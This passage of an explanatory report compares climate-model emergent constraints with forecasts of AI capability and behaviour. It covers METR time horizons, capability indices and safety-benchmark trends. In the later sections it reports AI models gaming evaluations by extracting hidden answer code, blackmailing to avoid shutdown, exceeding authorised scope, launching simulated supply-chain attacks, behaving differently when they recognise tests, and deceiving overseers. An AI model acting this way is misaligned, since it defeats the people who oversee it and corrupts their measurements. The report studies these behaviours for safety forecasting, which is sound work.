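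As an invented example of what the replacement does, suppose two models disagree about how much extra sunlight reaches a patch of ocean as low clouds change. The coefficients for sea temperature and inversion strength are in W/m² per degree, and the changes in both factors are in degrees per degree of global warming.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's coefficients (sea temperature, inversion) | 1.5, −1.0 | 0.4, −1.0 |
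| Future changes (sea temperature, inversion) | 1.0, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Forecast with the model's own coefficients | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Forecast with observed coefficients (1.2, −1.2) | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The gap between the two forecasts shrinks from 0.94 to 0.12. The remaining gap is there because the models still project different amounts of change in the sea and the inversion.

### The result for clouds

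Ceppi and Nowack (2021) applied this method to clouds worldwide. Earlier studies had mostly focused on the main regions of low cloud and related clouds to local conditions. Ceppi and Nowack instead used conditions across the surrounding 105° of longitude and 55° of latitude, because distant warming can also affect clouds.

This requires a very large number of coefficients. A window made of boxes 5° wide would contain 231 boxes, so five factors would need 1,155 coefficients for each location. Twenty years of monthly data provide only 240 data points, so ordinary least squares could fit the past perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them useless for prediction.

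Ceppi and Nowack used ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + α Σθ²

The first sum measures how far the predictions ŷ are from the data. The second penalises large coefficients, so the method tends to spread an effect over neighbouring boxes rather than give adjacent boxes huge coefficients of opposite sign. Researchers choose the penalty's strength, α, by fitting part of the historical record and checking the predictions on the rest.

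They trained the functions with five factors but needed only two for the forecast, surface temperature and the stability of the lower atmosphere. Across 52 CMIP5 and CMIP6 models, the predicted global cloud feedback had a correlation of 0.87 with the feedback each model simulated after a quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Unlike the correlations behind emergent constraints, this one measures how well a model's past behaviour predicts the same model's future, given that model's changes in temperature and stability.

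Ceppi and Nowack applied four sets of observed coefficients to each of the 52 models, producing 208 corrected forecasts. After adding the prediction error, they estimated a global cloud feedback of 0.43 ± 0.35 W/m² per degree (a 90% range). The IPCC's central estimate was almost the same, 0.42, but its 90% range was wider, from −0.10 to 0.94.

The difference matters most for high values of ECS. With the forcing and the other feedbacks held at the IPCC's central values, the IPCC's range for cloud feedback would allow an ECS of 2.3 to 6.1 °C, and Ceppi and Nowack's range would allow 2.6 to 4.9 °C. Uncertainty in the other feedbacks would widen both ranges.

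The researchers did not fit the coefficients to any simulated future, so their method is less vulnerable to chance correlations than most emergent constraints. Some risk remains, because they chose the two factors for their importance in the models' response to warming. A new generation of models would provide a cleaner test.

### Extrapolation and nonlinearity

Any function learned from the past few decades has to extrapolate to a warmer world. Nowack and Watson-Parris therefore recommend linear methods for now, since flexible ones can behave erratically outside the range of their training data. They describe a flexible statistical model, trained only on historical temperatures, whose forecast of future warming soon drifted back towards its long-run average. A version with a simple energy-balance equation built in reproduced the warming simulated by a full climate model.

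Linear methods fail when the real relationship is curved, as it is for water vapour in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. The amount of vapour entering the stratosphere depends roughly exponentially on the temperature of the air just below. In simulations with quadrupled carbon dioxide, models' responses range from almost no change to more than three times today's concentration.

If each degree of warming there adds 10% to the water vapour, ten degrees add 159%, but a straight line fitted to small temperature changes predicts only 100%. Taking the logarithm of the water vapour makes the relationship linear. In the study that Nowack and Watson-Parris describe, this step raised the correlation between predicted and simulated responses from 0.80 to 0.90.

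The correction was possible because scientists already knew the shape of the curve. But for the effect of aerosols on clouds, they know only that the curve is nonlinear, and they have few observations of air as clean as it was before industrialisation. Curves of different shapes can fit the data equally well and give different estimates for cleaner air.

Another risk is confounding, where some other variable affects both the controlling factors and the clouds. The learned relationship could break down if that variable changed differently in future. Nowack and Watson-Parris expect this to cause poor predictions in the warmer-world test, but only if the models simulate the confounding variable realistically.

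### The uncertainty it leaves untouched

Controlling factor analysis corrects climate models' estimates of how strongly clouds respond to their surroundings, but it still relies on the models for how those surroundings will change. Any disagreement among the models about those changes remains in the final range. If all the models are wrong in the same way, that range may be both too narrow and in the wrong place.

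This is a serious problem for clouds, because surface temperature is the most important factor and models have failed to reproduce the recent pattern of ocean warming. If the eastern Pacific continued to warm more slowly than the rest of the tropics, contrary to model projections, even perfect observed coefficients would give the wrong cloud feedback. The 52-model test cannot detect this error, because it compares each model only with its own future.

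Nowack and Watson-Parris suggest putting alternative patterns of warming into the observed function to see how much the result changes. This would measure the method's sensitivity to errors in the assumed pattern, but it would not show which pattern to expect.

The method also estimates only one feedback, which researchers still have to combine with the others to get ECS, so it suits assessments that add up feedbacks one by one. Nowack and Watson-Parris see existing emergent constraints as a source of ideas about which processes to study, and controlling factor analysis as a way to check them. They do not expect the method to make emergent constraints obsolete.

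### Keeping recent observations for testing

Nowack and Watson-Parris also recommend that modelling groups stop tuning their models to observations after an agreed date, such as 2005, and use the later years only as a test. A model tuned to the whole record may match it well without being able to predict observations it was not tuned to.

Watson-Parris and colleagues have built a benchmark on this principle. The historical simulations in CMIP6 end in 2014, so the benchmark reserves all later observations for testing. Models must also simulate three past climates, the oldest from 127,000 years ago. Models that learn directly from data also have to predict the future of existing climate models from those models' simulated past. This last test resembles the warmer-world test in controlling factor analysis.

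The benchmark targets regional temperature and rainfall in 2050, not ECS. Its designers chose this partly because observed warming constrains the next few decades much better than the eventual equilibrium. They cite recent work in which targeted changes to a model shifted its ECS substantially but left its TCR almost the same.

They caution that natural variability strongly affects a record of about ten years, so a model that matches the record may still be wrong about 2050. The record is also a fair test only of models that were not tuned to it. Developers of newer models have already seen those years and will have to show that they did not tune their models to them.

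## Have trends across AI models predicted the capabilities of later ones?

Trends have done well at predicting broad averages of test scores about a year ahead, but they have often underestimated how quickly AI models would learn to do long tasks. By mid-2026 the main test of task length had become too easy for the models, so researchers could no longer tell which of several trends was right. Forecasts of test scores have also been a poor guide to how much work AI can do inside the companies that build it.

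### Observables and targets in AI

| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Models in one CMIP generation | Released AI models |
| Observable, X | A feature of today's climate | A score that researchers can measure now |
| Target, Y | ECS or a single feedback | A property of a later or larger model |
| Case to predict | The Earth | The next model |
| Wait for the answer | Decades or longer | Months |

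The next AI model is the same kind of thing as the models in the ensemble, so exchangeability is easier to defend for it than for the Earth. But it is usually more capable than any of them, so the forecast extrapolates the trend beyond the data.

Researchers forecast the capabilities of later models either by correlating two properties across models, as an emergent constraint does, or by plotting one property against release date and extending the line. A release date does not cause a capability, so the second method assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace.

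### Predicting one score from another

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's performance improves with the amount of computing used to train it. Researchers usually find one by training many models of different sizes, which is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) instead used about 100 models that were already public.

Models from different developers get different performance from the same computing. Ruan found that a few underlying capabilities could account for this variation. With a single capability S, the relationship has two steps:

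S = θ log C + ν

Y = σ(α + βS)

C is the training compute, and θ and ν describe how efficiently one family of models turns compute into capability. Y is the score on the task of interest, and α and β are the same for every family. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

If α is −6 and β is 1, for example, models with S at 2, 4, 6 and 8 score 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. The score seems to jump even though S rises steadily. AI researchers call abilities that seem to jump like this "emergent", a term unrelated to emergent constraints. Ruan found that several of these abilities followed a smooth curve and could be predicted from small models.

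Ruan also reported that scores on simpler tests precisely predicted how well models such as GPT-4 performed as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps. This is close to an emergent constraint, with the simple tests as X and agent performance as Y. However, X can be measured only once the new model exists. A forecast for an unbuilt model has to start from compute and assume that the developer's efficiency will not change.

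Since then, developers have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that improvement had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. If so, a relationship between general test scores and programming ability in older models could lead forecasters to underestimate the programming ability of newer ones.

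### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend extrapolation comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task.

METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

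p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that a human completes in time t, and k sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours or has an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses GPT-5 as an example, when its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

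Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The table gives the horizon's doubling time in days.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, the new tasks made the line steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The choice of starting year had an even larger effect.

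Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. After another year, the horizon would be about 19 hours if it doubled every 196 days, or about 90 hours if it doubled every 89 days. These forecasts come from the same data but differ by a factor of almost five.

### How accurate is the human yardstick?

The horizons also depend on how long people take to do the tasks. METR had measured this for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and estimated the rest. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human sample is small and biased and that the tasks are contrived. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than real work, and that its human times are probably too long because the people it hired had less context than someone who does similar work every day.

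ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same.

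The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length. This could happen if stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. Their times would then be too short, and METR would underestimate how quickly the horizons were growing.

### Checking the forecasts

Forecasters can check a prediction of AI capabilities against new models within months. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 320 minutes and compares the two trends with METR's later measurements. Values are 50% horizons in hours, with 95% ranges in brackets.

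| Model | Date | 196-day trend | 89-day trend | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 7 | 9 | 12 (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 8 | 14 | At least 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 | 28 | 11 (5–40), 71 (13–11,400) or over 270 |

The first two results only weakly favour the faster trend. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 includes both forecasts, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's own staff called the measurement extremely noisy. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and failed few, so the data set only a loose upper limit on its horizon. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

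The starting value was also uncertain. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, and METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a curve-fitting mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A lower starting value would lower both forecasts by the same proportion, putting them even further below the first two measurements.

The three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, come from one set of test runs. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270.

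Under METR's usual rule, the slower trend's prediction was almost exactly right, but under either of the other two rules, even the faster trend's prediction was much too low. METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement. The time horizon here depended on the model's behaviour as well as its ability, and a model's tendency to cheat may follow a different trend from its skill.

The old tasks could not be used to check forecasts of 19 or 90 hours for November 2026, since both are above the 16-hour limit. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next evaluation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.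 But when the models designed new AI evaluations, METR staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Cyber tasks and the Epoch index

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, first estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. It later shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and by May 2026 the newest models had exceeded both trends.

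Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Fitting a steeper line after each miss will always improve the match with past models. But when the misses are all in the same direction, the underlying rate has probably changed, and there is little reason to expect the latest line to fit later models.

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score, has been steadier. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 implied a best score of about 166 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 167 that month.

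The same method would have done worse a few years earlier. Epoch found that the index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, so the earlier rate was roughly 8 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 gives about 154 for September 2026, which is 13 points too low. Averaging over many tests reduces the noise from each one, but it can't prevent forecast errors when the pace of progress changes across the whole industry.

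There are already signs that growth has sped up further. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's data, says OpenAI's internal version of the index has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is small, and the two versions may not be fully comparable.

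### Has progress sped up again?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.

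Part of the evidence was Anthropic's internal capability index, which began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. The faster rate is about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15.

The same points can support other lines. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, argued on the forum LessWrong that they also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR had argued against a jump alone. The forecasts for the following year differ considerably:

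| Reading of the data | Forecast rise over the next year (points) |
|---|---|
| Lasting change to about twice the old slope | 29 |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the old slope | 25 |
| Jump, then the old slope | 15 |

The forecast also depends on what caused the acceleration. If AI is speeding up its own development, the faster pace could continue or increase. If Anthropic was catching up with competitors or spending more, growth could slow once it had caught up or spending levelled off. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Catching up would also explain how Anthropic could double its pace while the best score on Epoch's index rose at nearly the same rate as before.

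Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### From test scores to research work

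Some forecasters use the Epoch index to predict time horizons, so the index is X and the horizon is Y. Among the models that METR has measured, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the index rose 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months.

This relationship looks like an emergent constraint, but the evidence for it is weaker than the correlation suggests. Newer models score higher on almost every test, so almost any two scores will correlate across several years of models. A better check would be to compare models released at about the same time and see whether their horizons differ with their index scores as the rule predicts.

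Naam compared the rule's forecasts with data on real research tasks inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, models completed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for flawed tasks and tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The index implied about 6 and 9 hours, which is 41 and 33 times as long. Some of the gap was expected, because an expert with full context may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

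Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the test trends. How well the evidence supports this depends on which success rate is used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures can be roughly compared with the test trends by fitting METR's type of curve to them, with each range placed at its geometric midpoint.

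| Success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 14 hours | 4.9 times |

Over the same seven months, METR's slower trend implies growth by a factor of 2.1, and its faster trend a factor of 5.3. The 50% horizon on real work grew at a rate between the two, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar, so a forecast of reliable performance on real work based on those tasks could be much too optimistic.

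These estimates use only two points for each month, and the 80% row lies well outside the data. Researchers may also have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

### Related models

Like climate models, AI models are not fully independent of one another. Developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text, reuse published methods and sometimes train one model on another's answers (distillation).

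*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options, models picking wrong answers at random would agree 33% of the time. Larger, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

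Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even after adjusting for the fact that two accurate models agree more often because both are right. Counting each newer model as independent evidence may therefore overstate how much evidence there is.

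METR's trend draws on a particularly narrow set of models. Every model with a new estimate in METR's January table of changes came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and several were successors to others in the table. This may help in forecasting the next model from either company, which will probably share much of its predecessor's data and training. But it gives less reason to trust the trend for another developer's models, or after a change in training method.

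## Can trends in today's AI models constrain the behaviour of future systems?

The evidence so far suggests that trends in today's models constrain the behaviour of future systems only weakly. Behaviour here means how a model uses its capabilities, such as whether it reports its work honestly, stays within the limits its user has set, and solves a task instead of exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which AI researchers call reward hacking. More capable models behave better on some tests and worse on others, and the direction of the correlation sometimes changes from one set of models to the next. Developers also train their models to improve their scores on these tests.

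An emergent constraint on AI behaviour would use a model's score on a behavioural test today (X) to predict how a later, more capable system behaves in real use (Y). The snow constraint was credible because it had a physical mechanism, held up in new models, and used an X that meant the same thing in each one. All three conditions are hard to meet when forecasting AI behaviour.

### How safety scores vary with capability

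In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They scored the capability of 26 chat models using 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the weighted combination of results that varied most between models, and it captured 71% of the variation across the tests. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, which measures how similarly the two rank the models. In the table, a positive value means that more capable models scored as safer.

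| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite trick prompts | −0.31 |
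| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ethical violations in text adventure games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so the three safety benchmarks most correlated with capability track it about as closely as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A developer could train a larger model, raise its scores on these benchmarks and present that as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

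The benchmarks with high correlations mostly test what a model knows, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. Ren and colleagues noted this pattern but warned against relying on it without measuring each benchmark. Some of the weaker correlations may also be due to chance, because with 26 models a single correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be significant at the 5% level.

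The choice of metric can also decide the result. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, it splits into two parts:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but states 85% is less well calibrated, but its score is better, at 0.06. Across models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and a good Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone.

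### Do the correlations survive in newer models?

Later studies disagree about whether more capable models behave better or worse. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (the correlation between compute and honesty was −0.60). *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.10 between a model's general quality and its tendency to behave safely.

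The sign of a correlation can also change with scale. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.989 between reasoning and truthfulness scores across the eight Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. In larger models from several other families, the correlation was above +0.78. Anyone who had extended the Pythia trend to larger models would have predicted the wrong direction with great confidence. The eight models resemble a single-model ensemble in climate science, where a very tight relationship may mean only that the models are alike.

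Even within a model family, size has no consistent effect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares smaller and larger versions of the same models on tasks that pressure them to hit a performance target. Some larger versions broke rules that the smaller ones had followed, but the largest Qwen3.6 model was markedly safer than the smaller one.

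*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an out-of-sample test. It compared how often models avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios with their scores on two knowledge tests. Across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the correlation was −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave worse.

They then added 19 models in two stages. The first six gave a correlation of +0.54. Before testing the other 13, they predicted that the correlation for all the models together would be between −0.20 and +0.25, with an uncertainty interval that excluded the original −0.44. The 13 gave +0.01. The full set gave −0.16, which was in the predicted range, but its interval still included −0.44. The original relationship looks weaker in the new models, though the change could be due to chance.

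A small sample had already misled the same researchers once. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between correctly recognising safe behaviour in records of agents' work and not carrying out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

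Their data also suggest that capability may be the wrong predictor of behaviour. Models with similar knowledge scores behaved differently depending on their developer. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks averaged −0.14. A developer's training methods may therefore predict its next model's conduct better than capability does.

### The case for optimism

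Developers' own scores have mostly improved as their models became more capable. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, set out the evidence in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. Early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning had worried him because OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in tests and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on tests of its code.

Anthropic's main measure is an automated audit, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third scores the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) did much better on this audit than Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) did better still. Leike says that OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over roughly the same period.

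His best argument is that targeted changes to training worked. Anthropic wrote training data to stop behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate of such behaviour was close to zero. Anthropic also removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised tests, its audit score should have got worse. Instead, the final model recognised tests less often and misbehaved less.

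*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by another alignment researcher, also describes models becoming more aligned on several measures as they become more capable. The author sees little sign of models scheming or colluding, which lets developers use them to monitor one another, and hopes this will continue. The author adds that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes.

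Anthropic's later releases broadly continued the trend, with exceptions. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.5 overall, though some kinds of misbehaviour increased. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the company's results, Claude Mythos Preview had the best score up to then for misaligned behaviour, about 1.4 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found that it made up facts slightly more often.

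### Why a more capable model could still be riskier

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model "by a significant margin", but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. *Section 4a* of the same summary quotes both statements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

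The two statements are compatible because the expected harm depends on more than the rate of misbehaviour:

expected harm = number of tasks × rate of misbehaviour × average harm per case

If the rate of harmful behaviour halves, the expected harm still rises when people give the model more than twice as many tasks, or when each case does more than twice as much damage. A more capable model is likely to get more tasks, more independence and more access.

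A newer AI model can do things its predecessors could not. Suppose an older model is able to carry out a cyberattack in 5% of test runs and does so in half of those, while a newer one is able to in 60% of runs and does so in 30% of those. The newer model attacks less often when able, but its overall attack rate is 18% instead of 2.5%. A low attack rate may therefore reflect inability, which disappears as models improve.

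Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives another reason for doubt. It argues that today's models pursue something like apparent task success, probably because of poor reinforcement learning rather than a coherent plan to do harm. This tendency matters less while people can check the work, but Leike acknowledges that current methods rely on researchers being able to read and understand what models produce, and that this will become harder as models surpass people.

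### One model, opposite trends

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows how much the choice of X matters. Most of the figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reported the figures in the second row, and Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported those in the last.

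| Measure | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misbehaviour flagged in simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Attempts to go beyond authorised scope | OpenAI | 48% | None |
| False data labels in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulated cyber tests | UK AI Security Institute | 6.3% | 29.2% |

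Astra improved on the first three measures but got much worse on the last. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. The UK AI Security Institute found no such attacks by the older GPT-5.5, although it used a smaller set of tests for that model. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off in these tests, and nothing real was at risk.

In an earlier set of tests described in the system card, Astra faced hard cybersecurity challenges where previous attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. It misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it. The rate of misbehaviour therefore depended heavily on how clearly the instructions set the limits.

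The institute's trend alone cannot show whether Astra was more willing to break the rules or just better at carrying out attacks. OpenAI's trend does not show how Astra would behave in situations OpenAI didn't test. Each trend could accurately reflect what it measures but mislead about what the other measures.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks and finds that tests of the same capability rank models in similar orders, while tests of the same safety concept often do not. The safety tests may still be good, since a concept such as fairness or honesty may cover several distinct behaviours. But a trend in one behaviour is weak evidence about the others.

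Some scores also don't measure what they appear to measure. R-Judge, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues tested, checks whether a model can tell safe from unsafe actions in records of agents' work. A program that answers "unsafe" every time would get a headline score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models scored.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change the behaviour researchers measure without changing the behaviour they want to predict. A climate model's simulated snow does not depend on whether researchers measure it, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run.

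Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If a is the share of runs in which it does so, and u is its rate of misbehaviour in the rest, then

measured rate = (1 − a) × u

If u stays at 10% and a rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate falls from 9.8% to 7.9%. The score improves by almost a fifth, even though the model behaves the same way when it does not detect a test.

OpenAI's simulated coding tasks can help check how large this effect might be. The company replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own staff with each model, and flagged 73 cases of severe misbehaviour by Sol and 34 by Astra. Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. By the formula, that difference would lower the measured rate by 7%, but Astra's rate was 53% lower than Sol's. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned a test,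 Astra had 57% fewer severe flags.

That makes evaluation awareness unlikely to explain most of the improvement, but does not rule it out, since a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Evaluation awareness could explain the whole fall only if Astra recognised about 55% of the tasks as tests and behaved perfectly in all of those.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence either way. It had only three days for its tests, and Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of Apollo's samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one.

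Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the UK institute's cyber tests, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the tests exaggerate the danger. But models from other developers have wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were fake and then gone beyond their authorised scope. A model's belief that it is in a simulation is therefore limited reassurance.

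### Training against the score

Developers use safety tests to improve their models as well as to measure them. When Anthropic wrote training data to prevent blackmail, the measured rate fell to almost zero. The model may have learned a general rule about not harming people to reach a goal, in which case its behaviour should also improve in untested situations. Or it may have learned to behave well only in scenarios that resemble the training data, which would produce the same score.

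Climate modellers face a milder version of this problem when they tune a model to match satellite measurements. AI developers routinely train against known failures, and it would be irresponsible not to.

The remedy is to keep some tests out of training. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI used an attacker model to write trick prompts, and generated half of them with a version that was not used in Astra's training. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, and to add that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model will be reliable in other settings.

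Once a developer has seen a model fail a held-out test and changed training in response, the next model's score on that test is no longer independent evidence.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and better at staying within its authorised scope. The system card also reported fewer flags for deception.

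Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. OpenAI had just reported progress in both areas.

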